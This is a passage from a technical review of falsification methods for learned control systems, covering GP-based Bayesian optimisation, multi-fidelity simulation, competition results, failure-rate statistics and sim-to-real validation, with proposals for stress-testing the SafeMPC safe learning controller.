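The engineer has no formula for how the robustness value depends on e, because the value comes out of a whole simulated run. Bayesian optimisation fits a GP to the values seen so far and uses it to decide where to look next:

1. Simulate a few environments and record their robustness values.
2. Fit a GP to these values, which gives a mean μ(e) and a standard deviation σ(e) for every e.
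3. Choose the e with the smallest lower bound μ(e) − βσ(e).
4. Simulate that environment. If the value is negative, report a counterexample. Otherwise, add the value to the data and go back to step 2.

The lower bound can be small either because the GP predicts a low value or because it has so little data nearby that the value could be low. The search therefore alternates between following up near misses and visiting unexplored environments.

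SafeOpt uses the same kind of bound to avoid failures on a real system. But a failure in a simulator does no damage, so a falsifier tests the point where the bound is lowest.

### A separate model for each part of the specification

A specification with several parts combines their values by taking the minimum or maximum, which produces kinks. The usual kernels assume a smooth function, so a GP fitted to the combined value can be badly wrong near a kink even where its predicted uncertainty is small. Ghosh and colleagues instead fit one GP to each basic requirement, or predicate, and then combine the predictions.

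For example, suppose e can lie between −0.3 and 1.3 and a run must keep two margins positive. The first margin is 0.5 − 0.4e and the second is 0.1 + 0.3e, but the search does not know these formulas. It has simulated three environments:

| e | First margin | Second margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A single GP is fitted only to the last column. Those values are symmetric about e = 0.5, and so is the permitted range, so the GP makes the same prediction at both ends and the search has no basis for choosing between them. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 and no noise, the GP predicts −0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.10 at both e = −0.3 and e = 1.3.

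Two separate GPs use the middle columns, where one margin falls with e and the other rises. They predict 0.025 for the first margin at e = 1.3 and 0.043 for the second at e = −0.3. The standard deviation is again 0.10 at both ends, so with β = 2 the lower bounds are about −0.18 and −0.16, and the search picks e = 1.3. The simulation there gives a first margin of −0.02, so it is a counterexample. At e = −0.3 the smaller margin would have been 0.01, so simulating there would have found no failure. That would have wasted only one simulation here, but with many environment parameters the search has far more points to choose from.

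For longer specifications, Ghosh and colleagues write the formula as a tree, with the predicates as leaves and a minimum or maximum at each branching point. They replace each leaf with the lower bound from its own GP and work up the tree. Raising a leaf's value never lowers the value at the top, so the result is a lower bound for the whole specification. They next simulate the e for which this bound is smallest.

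The tree does not remove every kink, because "always" is also a minimum, taken over all the time steps of a run, and the method leaves it inside the predicate. In one of the paper's tests, a single GP models the smallest distance between a car and an obstacle over 100 steps. That distance can have a kink wherever the time step of closest approach changes. A separate GP for each step would avoid these kinks but require 100 GPs.

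### What the theory guarantees

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the search can also end with a positive result. If the smallest lower bound over all permitted e is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the range contains no counterexample. For q predicates, the confidence scaling is

β = B₁ + … + B_q + 4λ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + I₁ + … + I_q).

(The paper writes √β for this factor.) Here Bᵢ bounds the RKHS norm of the i-th predicate, λ is the noise scale, and Iᵢ is the information gained about that predicate from the simulations so far. The noise term has the same form as in SafeMPC, so it is again too small for the underlying theorem when λ is small. This matters less for a simulator because most simulators return exactly the same run for the same e, and without noise a factor of Bᵢ is already large enough for the i-th GP.

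The condition still requires the norm bounds, and an engineer has no better way to find them here than for the dynamics of a real system. It also requires the true minimum of the lower bound over all e. The lower bound takes little compute to evaluate, but finding its minimum is a hard optimisation problem. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the minimum by starting a local search from many random points.

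A second theorem limits the number of simulations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst value found after n simulations is within ε of the true worst value, where n satisfies

n / (β² γ) = C/ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ²),

and γ is the information capacity of the nq values that n simulations produce. (The paper subtracts the two values in the wrong order, which would make the statement trivially true, but the proof is evidently meant for the version given here.) The bound has the same form as the one for SageMPC and is just as poor a guide to how many simulations to budget for.

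### Tests on learned controllers

In the paper's first test, which has no controller, the search minimises the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. This function is negative on only about 1.6% of the interval, around a kink near w = 3.9. Ghosh and colleagues ran the search 15 times, each time with five random starting points and 50 further evaluations. With separate GPs for the sine and the cosine, the search converged to the minimum after about five evaluations in all 15 runs. With a single GP, it took more than 35 evaluations, and in five runs it did not find the minimum.

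In the second test, a car approaches an obstacle 5 metres away at 3 metres per second. At each of 100 time steps, a faulty sensor may place the obstacle anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, so e has 100 components. Over ten repetitions with 250 simulations each, Bayesian optimisation found more collisions than random sampling. In the worst collision it found, the car went 0.014 metres past the obstacle on average, compared with 0.007 for random sampling.

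A GP with 100 inputs would normally need far more than 250 data points. Here 250 were probably enough because the dangerous cases are simple ones in which the sensor places the obstacle too far away for long stretches. Random sampling almost never produces such cases, because 100 independent errors largely cancel out and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.03 metres.

The remaining tests used controllers trained by reinforcement learning in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. Ghosh and colleagues varied the conditions around those the controllers had trained on, with 200 simulations per search and ten repetitions:

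- Reacher is a robot arm that has to reach a target, with six uncertain quantities. A run is safe if the arm reaches the target or does not rotate too much. Separate GPs found more counterexamples than a single GP, with an average worst value of −0.128 compared with −0.121. Random sampling found no counterexample in three of the ten repetitions.
- Mountain car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with five uncertain quantities. A run is safe if the car arrives quickly, or if it stays near its starting point and within a speed limit. For a controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, separate GPs reached an average worst value of −0.54 and a single GP −0.39.

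On the mountain car with the PPO controller, the single GP found fewer counterexamples than random sampling. This is the paper's strongest evidence for modelling the parts separately, because it shows that an unsuitable model can be worse than none. (The paper reports an average worst value of −0.044 for random sampling, which would make it far worse than the single GP on this measure, so this may be a typo for −0.44.) The result was similar but less drastic for a controller trained with a different algorithm, DDPG.

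However, the number of counterexamples is a questionable measure. Once a search has found one failure, it can raise its count by simulating almost the same environment repeatedly, and the engineer learns little from the extra runs. The number of simulations each method needed to find its first counterexample would have been more informative. The baselines were also weak, because none was an established falsification tool.

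### Mixing cheap and accurate simulators

Engineers often have more than one simulator of the same system. A coarse one may run 20 times as fast as an accurate one but sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, let the search choose the simulator as well as the environment. The method links the two robustness values by

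ρ_accurate(e) = η ρ_cheap(e) + gap(e).

The number η describes how strongly the two simulators agree overall, and a GP models the gap that remains after the low-fidelity value is multiplied by η. Suppose η is 0.8, a low-fidelity run gives 0.10, and earlier comparisons suggest a gap of −0.10 nearby. The predicted high-fidelity value is then 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.02, so the environment is worth testing in the high-fidelity simulator even though it looked safe in the low-fidelity one.

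To choose the next run, the method estimates how much each option would reduce the uncertainty about where the worst e lies, and divides this by the compute the run needs. Suppose an accurate run yields 1 unit of information for 5 units of compute, and a less accurate run yields 0.4 for 1. The scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the method chooses the less accurate run. It switches to the accurate simulator once further less accurate runs would each yield less than 0.2 units of information.

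In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues tested this on learned controllers for a cart-pole, the mountain car and a lunar lander. The method ran 10% to 24% fewer accurate simulations than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They assumed that an accurate simulation takes five times as long as a less accurate one, so moving 24% of the runs to the less accurate simulator saves about 19% of the total time. This saving was hypothetical, because their less accurate simulators were copies of the accurate one with noise added or with numbers rounded to two decimal places, and neither change makes a simulation five times faster. On the lunar lander, ordinary Bayesian optimisation found the worst failure, with an average lowest value of −0.55, compared with −0.36 and −0.49 for the two versions that mixed simulators.

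In a more realistic follow-up, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) measured how much computation each simulator needed, added a third simulator of intermediate accuracy and included three driving tasks. A highway simulator, for instance, needed less computation when it updated less often and contained fewer cars. The researchers reran the counterexamples from the less accurate simulators on the most accurate one and counted only those that also caused a failure there.

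| Task | Training algorithm | Cost of an accurate run relative to the cheapest | Reduction in cost per real counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PPO | 20.8 | 32–50% |
| Lunar lander | DDPG | 4.5 | 65–69% |
| Highway | DQN | 14.5 | 18–26% |
| Merging | DQN | 2.6 | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | DQN | 27.2 | 61–70% |

The reductions are relative to Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator alone, and each range covers the versions with two and three simulators. Adding a third simulator did not reliably help. In the merging task, the version with three simulators did half of its runs on the accurate simulator and another third on one that needed almost as much computation, so the 3% reduction was presumably for this version.

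The less accurate simulator needs less computation per run, but many of the counterexamples it finds are false alarms, which reduces the overall saving. In the highway scenario, the search with two simulators used the accurate one for 10.6% of its runs, so its average run took about 17% as much computation as an accurate run. The computation per real counterexample fell by only 26%. If that figure covers only the search, the average run revealed less than a quarter as many real failures as a run did when the search used only the accurate simulator.

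Shahrooei and colleagues calculate the relative cost of the accurate simulator by multiplying the ratio of running times by the similarity of the two simulators' trajectories. If the less accurate simulator runs ten times as fast but has a similarity of only one half, the relative cost is five. This steers the search away from unreliable simulators, but it also means that the table shows savings in this adjusted cost rather than in computing time. The saving in computing time should be somewhat larger.

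With a fixed number of runs, using only the accurate simulator found more real counterexamples than mixing simulators on every task except the lunar lander. TuRBO-1, a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on a region around the best point so far, found the most in the cart-pole, highway and merging tasks, using only accurate runs. Mixing simulators is therefore worthwhile when computing time is limited, and matters less when there is enough time for the accurate runs. Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that a linear link between simulators may be too simple for complex systems.

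*SimFusion* (2026), a framework for testing automated driving, learns to predict whether a fast simulator and an accurate one are likely to give the same verdict on a scenario, rather than predicting the accurate simulator's robustness value. It uses the accurate simulator only for scenarios where it predicts different verdicts.

### Other ways to search

Evolutionary algorithms are an older alternative to Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES, a widely used one, simulates candidate environments drawn from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness values. It therefore uses earlier results, but it does not build a model of robustness over the whole range of environments that could help identify unexplored regions. Ghosh and colleagues overstate this limitation when they argue that such methods do not use the information from earlier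 simulations.

Every method guided by robustness values faces the scale problem. One requirement for a simulated car states that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 during the first 4 seconds. The robustness value is the larger of two numbers, the highest engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the highest early speed. If the engine reaches 4,000, the robustness value is 1,000 whatever the car's speed, so it gives the search no information about how the inputs affect that speed. Separate GPs help because each one keeps its own data, but the tree still compares revolutions with speeds when it chooses the next run. The falsification tool ForeSee avoids this comparison by using a tree search to choose which part of the formula to falsify, then CMA-ES to look for inputs that falsify it.

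A gradient-based search requires information about how a small change in the input would change the robustness value, which a black-box simulator does not provide. One solution is to learn a substitute model that does. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits such a model to recorded runs, then uses optimal control, which calculates the best inputs for a stated goal, to look for inputs that cause a violation. These inputs must then be tested on the real system, because the violation may occur only in the substitute model.

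Reinforcement learning can also be used to search for failures. CRLFal trains a program to choose the inputs piece by piece while the simulation runs, and rewards it after each piece according to how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. GLLMPro instead uses a large language model, GPT-5, which receives the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values so far, and returns new inputs to try. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also examines using language models for this search.

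An annual competition compares such tools on shared problems. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table shows two of the problems. In the first, the tool must make a simulated car with automatic transmission reach a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. In the second, a neural network has to hold a levitating magnet at a changing reference position, and the tool must find reference signals for which the magnet does not settle in time. The numbers in brackets are the average number of simulations in successful trials.

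| Search method | Car: successful trials | Magnet: successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (277) |
| Bayesian optimisation, ConBO-LS | 5 of 10 (1,132) | 10 of 10 (76) |
| Bayesian optimisation, Part-X | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (146) |
| CMA-ES with tree search, ForeSee | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (127) |
| Simulated annealing with hand-written hints, ATheNA | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (53) |
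| Reinforcement learning, CRLFal | 10 of 10 (31) | no result |
| Language model, GLLMPro | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (158) |

ConBO-LS also models each requirement separately, but it accounts for how the requirements depend on one another. Part-X divides the range of e into regions and fits local GPs. Their ranking reversed between the two problems, so the details of a Bayesian method can matter as much as the decision to use one. The comparison on the car model is unfair to ConBO-LS, though, because it spent a single budget of 1,500 simulations on all ten requirements, while Part-X could use up to 2,000.

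GLLMPro solved the car problem with its first simulation in every trial. Its prompt contained the original signal names, "throttle" and "brake", from which a language model can easily guess that full throttle makes a car go fast. On the magnet problem, where the reference signal gives no such clue, GLLMPro needed twice as many simulations as ConBO-LS. ATheNA needed the fewest simulations on average for the magnet, but its developers had studied the magnet model beforehand to write the hints, and the organisers' independent check did not confirm its results on this problem.

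Some of the competition's problems are too easy to distinguish the methods. For one requirement on a line of five cars, random sampling needed 16 simulations on average and ConBO-LS needed 18. By contrast, no tool found a counterexample for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others. They also accepted partial results, since some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment and not every tool supports every requirement. The competition provides even less evidence about learned controllers, because the magnet and the condenser are the only models that they describe as having a neural-network controller.

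## What a proof and a failed search for failures each establish

SafeMPC applies an input only if the plan behind it is safe for every model within the error bounds, whereas a falsifier only has to find one condition under which a controller fails. Felix Berkenkamp co-authored both the SafeMPC paper by Koller and colleagues and the 2018 falsification paper by Ghosh and colleagues. The two methods use much of the same mathematics, and both need an RKHS norm bound for their GP's error bounds. However, SafeMPC's GP predicts how the system moves, while the falsifier's predicts how the margins in a simulated run depend on the conditions e.

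A norm bound that is too small does much more harm in SafeMPC than in falsification, because in SafeMPC it can lead to a safety violation on the real system. A falsifier that uses too small a bound may choose its next simulation badly, but any counterexample it reports is still valid for that simulator, because it comes from a simulation and not from the GP's prediction. Only a claim that no counterexample exists would depend on the norm bound.

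| | SafeMPC and similar controllers | Falsification |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At every step, while the system runs and learns | Usually before deployment, on a finished controller |
| What it needs | Valid error bounds, a safe set and a backup controller | A simulator, a range of conditions and a measurable specification |
| Where the risk lies | On the real system, if an assumption is wrong | Nowhere during the search, but a missed failure can occur later on the real system |
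| Conclusive result | A plan exists, so the constraints hold for every model within the bounds | A counterexample exists, so the controller fails in that simulation |
| Inconclusive result | The solver finds no plan, but a safe one may exist | The search finds no counterexample, but one may exist |

*D4+* (2025), which presents a method for finding dangerous driving manoeuvres, notes that finding a counterexample may be easier than proving safety. Falsification can also test controllers for which no proof is available. For example, reinforcement learning without a model of the system has no built-in guarantee, according to the overview by Schoellig and colleagues.

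### How much a series of successes shows

According to *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), a search continues until it finds a violation or uses up its budget of time or simulations. A search that finds no violation may simply have had too small a budget.

Random runs can put an upper bound on a controller's failure rate. If the controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in 48 independent runs is (1 − p)⁴⁸, which is about 5% when p is 6%. So 48 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. The table shows how many runs it takes to rule out lower rates.

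| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 6% figure does not apply to SafeMPC's 48 cart-pole rollouts without a failure, because the rollouts were not independent. In each of the six repetitions, the GP kept its data between episodes, so lucky early measurements could make all the later episodes safer. The failure rate probably also changes as the model improves, so there is no single failure probability to estimate.

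The six repetitions are independent, provided each had its own random noise. Here, a repetition counts as a failure if at least one of its eight episodes ends in a crash. None of the six failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. This bound applies to only one task, in which the cart always started at the same position with the pole upright.

The formula is also invalid when an optimiser chooses the runs. Suppose e lies between 0 and 1 and the controller fails whenever e is above 0.9. A search might find a near miss at 0.3 and spend 299 simulations close to it without finding a failure. The formula would then give a failure rate of at most 1%, although the true rate is 10% when e is uniformly random. With 299 random runs, the chance of finding no failure would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

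The formula also cannot turn the share of counterexamples in a search into a failure rate, because a good search concentrates on dangerous conditions and may produce many failures for a controller that rarely fails in normal use. To estimate a rate after a search, an engineer has to run new simulations under randomly drawn conditions. Each condition should be as common in the test as in real operation, because a controller that fails only on ice will look safe if the simulator rarely includes ice.

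A run can also succeed because nothing dangerous happened. If a simulated pedestrian stays on the pavement, for example, the run does not test how the car responds to pedestrians on the road. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulations of robots, therefore records separately whether a test triggered the intended danger and whether the robot then violated a safety condition.

### Random sampling of a learned safe set

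Some researchers use these statistics to check safe sets learned by neural networks. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) samples random states from such a set, simulates the controller from each one and counts the violations. The count gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the fraction of the set that is unsafe. The method still gives a bound if there are some violations, but each one raises it, as in the last column of the table above.

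*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses the violations to shrink the set. A neural network gives each state a value that is supposed to be higher for safer states. If the set contains all states with a value above 0 and the simulations fail from states with values of 0.02 and 0.05, the method raises the threshold to 0.05 and samples again. It stops when a round produces no violation or after a maximum number of rounds.

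SafeMPC assumes that the backup controller works from every state in the safe set, and showing that only a small share of the set is unsafe does not establish this. When SafeMPC's planner explores, it looks for states where the GP is uncertain rather than choosing at random, and the safe set may well be wrong at those states. A set that is 99% safe by volume could therefore fail in far more than 1% of plans.

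### What a proof does not cover

A proof guarantees nothing when its assumptions do not hold, though the system may still be safe, as it was in the cart-pole runs with β = 2. Even when the assumptions hold, it covers only the constraints the engineer wrote down. The cart-pole constraints concern the rail, the angle of the pole and the force on the cart, so the motor could overheat without violating any of them. Falsification has the same limitation, because a search detects only violations of its specification. *EAST* adds that its tests leave out physical quantities the simulator does not model, long-term effects and judgements about what is acceptable.

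A single failure can refute a deterministic guarantee but not a probabilistic one. LBMPC and the linear filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger have deterministic guarantees, so one violation proves that an assumption was false or that the software did not match the theory. δ-safety with δ = 0.01 permits an occasional failure, but five failures in 100 runs with fresh random noise would make the guarantee hard to believe, because the chance of five or more is only 0.3% at a true failure rate of 1%. A falsifier that can choose the measurement noise can select the rare noise that δ allows for, so the engineer has to repeat such a counterexample with new noise before blaming the assumptions.

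### When a counterexample exists only in the simulator

Ghosh and colleagues varied the physical parameters of their simulations because the simulator's values are only estimates of the true ones. This does not ensure that the counterexamples can occur in the real system, although they argue that it does. The true parameters may differ from those in the counterexample, and the simulator may have errors that no parameter describes, such as leaving out friction in the gears. Even rerunning counterexamples on a more accurate simulator, as Shahrooei and colleagues did, removes only the errors of the less accurate simulators and leaves those of the more accurate one.

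*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated tests with tests on a track. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. The researchers varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasts. In 2% of 1,294 simulations, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as a violation. They then selected seven tests and ran them 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

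| Result in the simulator | Tests | Runs on the track | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to conditions that failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests. Five of the eight runs in the first row were violations, and the other three were safe. One violation was a collision, in which the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward. The car's software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Another test had a closest distance of 5.85 metres in the simulator but led to a near miss at 1.94 metres on the track. Closest distances in a further test ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five real runs, so one run per condition is not enough on real equipment.

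The researchers also re-simulated four of the track runs using the pedestrian's actual timing, and measured the largest deviation in position or time between the simulated and real paths. If this deviation had a known upper limit, a guarantee could carry over from the simulator to the car. The average deviations were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, while the largest safety margin among the seven simulated tests was only 3.45 metres. The researchers conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

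Track tests cannot easily replace the simulator, because each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would take 50 to 75 hours for a single scenario, excluding setup. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, propose a quicker check for failures that may come from unrealistic sensor data. They describe the failed scenario in a formal language, search recorded real data for matching scenes, and test whether the failure also occurs there. This requires an existing recording of a matching scene.

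If the simulator's error has a known bound, some counterexamples found in simulation are certain to be failures of the real system too. Suppose the state must not exceed 1 and model errors can shift the final state by at most 0.1. If a simulated run ends at 1.15, the real state must be at least 1.05, so the real system also fails. A run that ends at 1.05 does not establish a real failure, because the real state could be as low as 0.95.

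Yang and Ozay (2021) prove a general version of this argument in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*. They search for scenarios in which suitable disturbances and sensor errors lead to a violation whatever the model error, as long as it stays within its bounds. Like the safety proof for SafeMPC, this argument fails if those bounds are wrong.

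### Searches against predictive controllers and safety filters

A literature search found no study that falsifies SafeMPC itself. The closest test is one of Yang and Ozay's examples, in which two cars approach an intersection without communicating. Each car runs the same MPC, which gives priority to the car that can cross sooner and makes the other slow down. Each car's estimate of its own position is accurate to within 0.25 metres, and its estimate of the other's position is accurate to within 1 metre.

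Dozens of simulations with random errors produced no violation, but Yang and Ozay's search found a collision. The two cars have identical positions and speeds, and the sensor errors make each car's controller calculate that it has priority, so both accelerate. Random errors would rarely stay this unfavourable for long. The MPC in this example does not learn and is not described as having a safety proof, so the collision does not refute a theorem. It does show that a few dozen random runs without a violation are weak evidence that a predictive controller is safe.

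Yang and Ozay also falsified a neural network trained on an MPC's demonstrations to steer around a parked truck. Under random errors, the car typically avoided the truck, but the search found a failure near the middle of the road, where the controller has to choose between passing on the left and on the right. More generally, they found that failures caused by sensor errors often lie near boundaries between two decisions. A safety filter or MPC can also have these boundaries, for example where it switches from a new plan to its stored one.

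In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026) tested filters that adjust each action of a simulated humanoid robot to avoid nearby obstacles but do not plan a return trajectory. (This Ghosh is not the first author of the 2018 paper.) They made the task harder in fixed stages instead of searching for the worst case. The table gives the number of time steps with a collision for four of the filters.

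| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Three of the filters look equally safe with five obstacles and differ only in the harder tests. Their exact ranking is less reliable, because a full run often took several hours and the researchers could do only a few. The lower count for the sliding-mode filter with 30 obstacles may be due to chance. The researchers also saw repeated "No Solution" messages, which suggest that the filter could not satisfy all its constraints at once, but they did not count them. That count would be among the most useful results for a predictive filter, because it would show how often safety depends on the fallback.

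### Proposals for testing SafeMPC

A falsifier could test each of SafeMPC's assumptions separately before anyone runs the controller on a real system. The tests below are proposals that the studies above did not run on SafeMPC.

**The error bounds.** For one simulated system, the engineer trains the GP as usual and searches for the state and input z with the smallest value of

βσ(z) − |g(z) − μ(z)|.

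A simulator makes this possible by supplying the true g at any point, including points that would be dangerous to visit. In the one-state example, βσ was 0.05. If the GP predicts 0.02 at some point and the simulator gives 0.09, the error is 0.07, so the value is −0.02 and the bound is wrong there. This error may not cause a crash, because the tube is wider than necessary. But if it recurs with new measurement noise, β is too small for a system the engineer considers possible. The engineer can repeat the search with different masses and friction coefficients, but finding no error would not prove that β is large enough for the real system.

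The search should also test whole tubes. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* found that the model with the smallest errors at individual points is not necessarily the most accurate over a whole trajectory.

To test the safe set and the backup controller, the search varies the physical parameters and the starting state within the safe set, and measures how close the system comes to violating its constraints under the backup controller. The stricter assumption from 2018 is easier to test, because a single simulated step that leaves the safe set is a counterexample. Under the relaxed assumption from 2019, only a constraint violation is a counterexample, and a finite simulation cannot rule out a later one.

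Tests should run the complete controller, because testing the parts separately would miss errors in the software and in how the parts work together. SafeMPC also changes with every measurement, so testing the controller after one set of data does not cover how it behaves after the next set. A single test run should therefore include the whole learning process, such as all eight cart-pole episodes.

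The test should also force the solver to fail at chosen steps. In theory, SafeMPC's stored plan keeps the system safe whichever steps these are. A 50-step rollout has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of failed steps, too many to try, so a search could concentrate on moments when the system is far from its safe set. A violation would mean that an error bound, the backup controller or the implementation is at fault. Possible causes would include the fixed β and the iterative calculation that Koller and colleagues stopped after a set number of rounds.

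Some failures will remain after any search, so a deployed system also needs a way to detect them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) lists unfamiliar sensor inputs, a wrong dynamics model and inaccurate safety values as causes of failure in learned filters. Its method halts the system when the filter can no longer keep the model's uncertainty below a threshold, which the paper demonstrates on a Jenga task. Halting suits a robot that can stand still, but not an upright pendulum, which would fall over.

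### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can also improve a controller or its proof of safety. Many researchers do this with barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level forms a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe states, and the conditions on the function ensure that the system cannot cross this boundary. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes as a powerful and common approach, repeats three steps:

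1. Propose a certificate that fits the data so far.
2. Search for a state that violates one of its conditions.
3. Add this state to the data and go back to step 1.

If the search in step 2 is an ordinary optimisation, the loop ends when the search finds nothing, which is not a proof. An SMT solver can provide one, because it either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated runs to propose a certificate for a car with a neural-network controller, then checks the certificate with an SMT solver. Unrepresentative simulations can therefore lead to a bad proposal but not to a false proof. The proof still applies only to the model of the car given to the solver.

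*Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) gives an incomplete proof. Its method retrains a neural barrier function on states near the boundary where the system moves in the wrong direction, but small parts of the boundary remain unproven even after training. A monitor therefore warns a human driver when the car could reach one of these parts within 50 time steps.

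Retraining can continue after deployment. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), a monitor collects new data from the running system, and the method uses it to retrain both the controller and its certificate. This finds problems that the simulator missed, but the real system has to encounter them first.

Even false alarms are useful to methods that search a learned substitute for the system. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes these methods as refining the substitute whenever a counterexample does not carry over to the original system.

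SafeMPC would need a different kind of correction, because adding simulated counterexamples to its GP would fit the GP to the simulator's dynamics and could worsen its predictions for the real system. It would be safer to fix the fault that the counterexample reveals, for example by increasing β, shrinking the safe set or redesigning the backup controller. The engineer would then have to repeat the search, because a change that removes one failure can cause another. The old counterexamples remain useful for checking the correction, but estimating the new failure rate requires fresh random runs.
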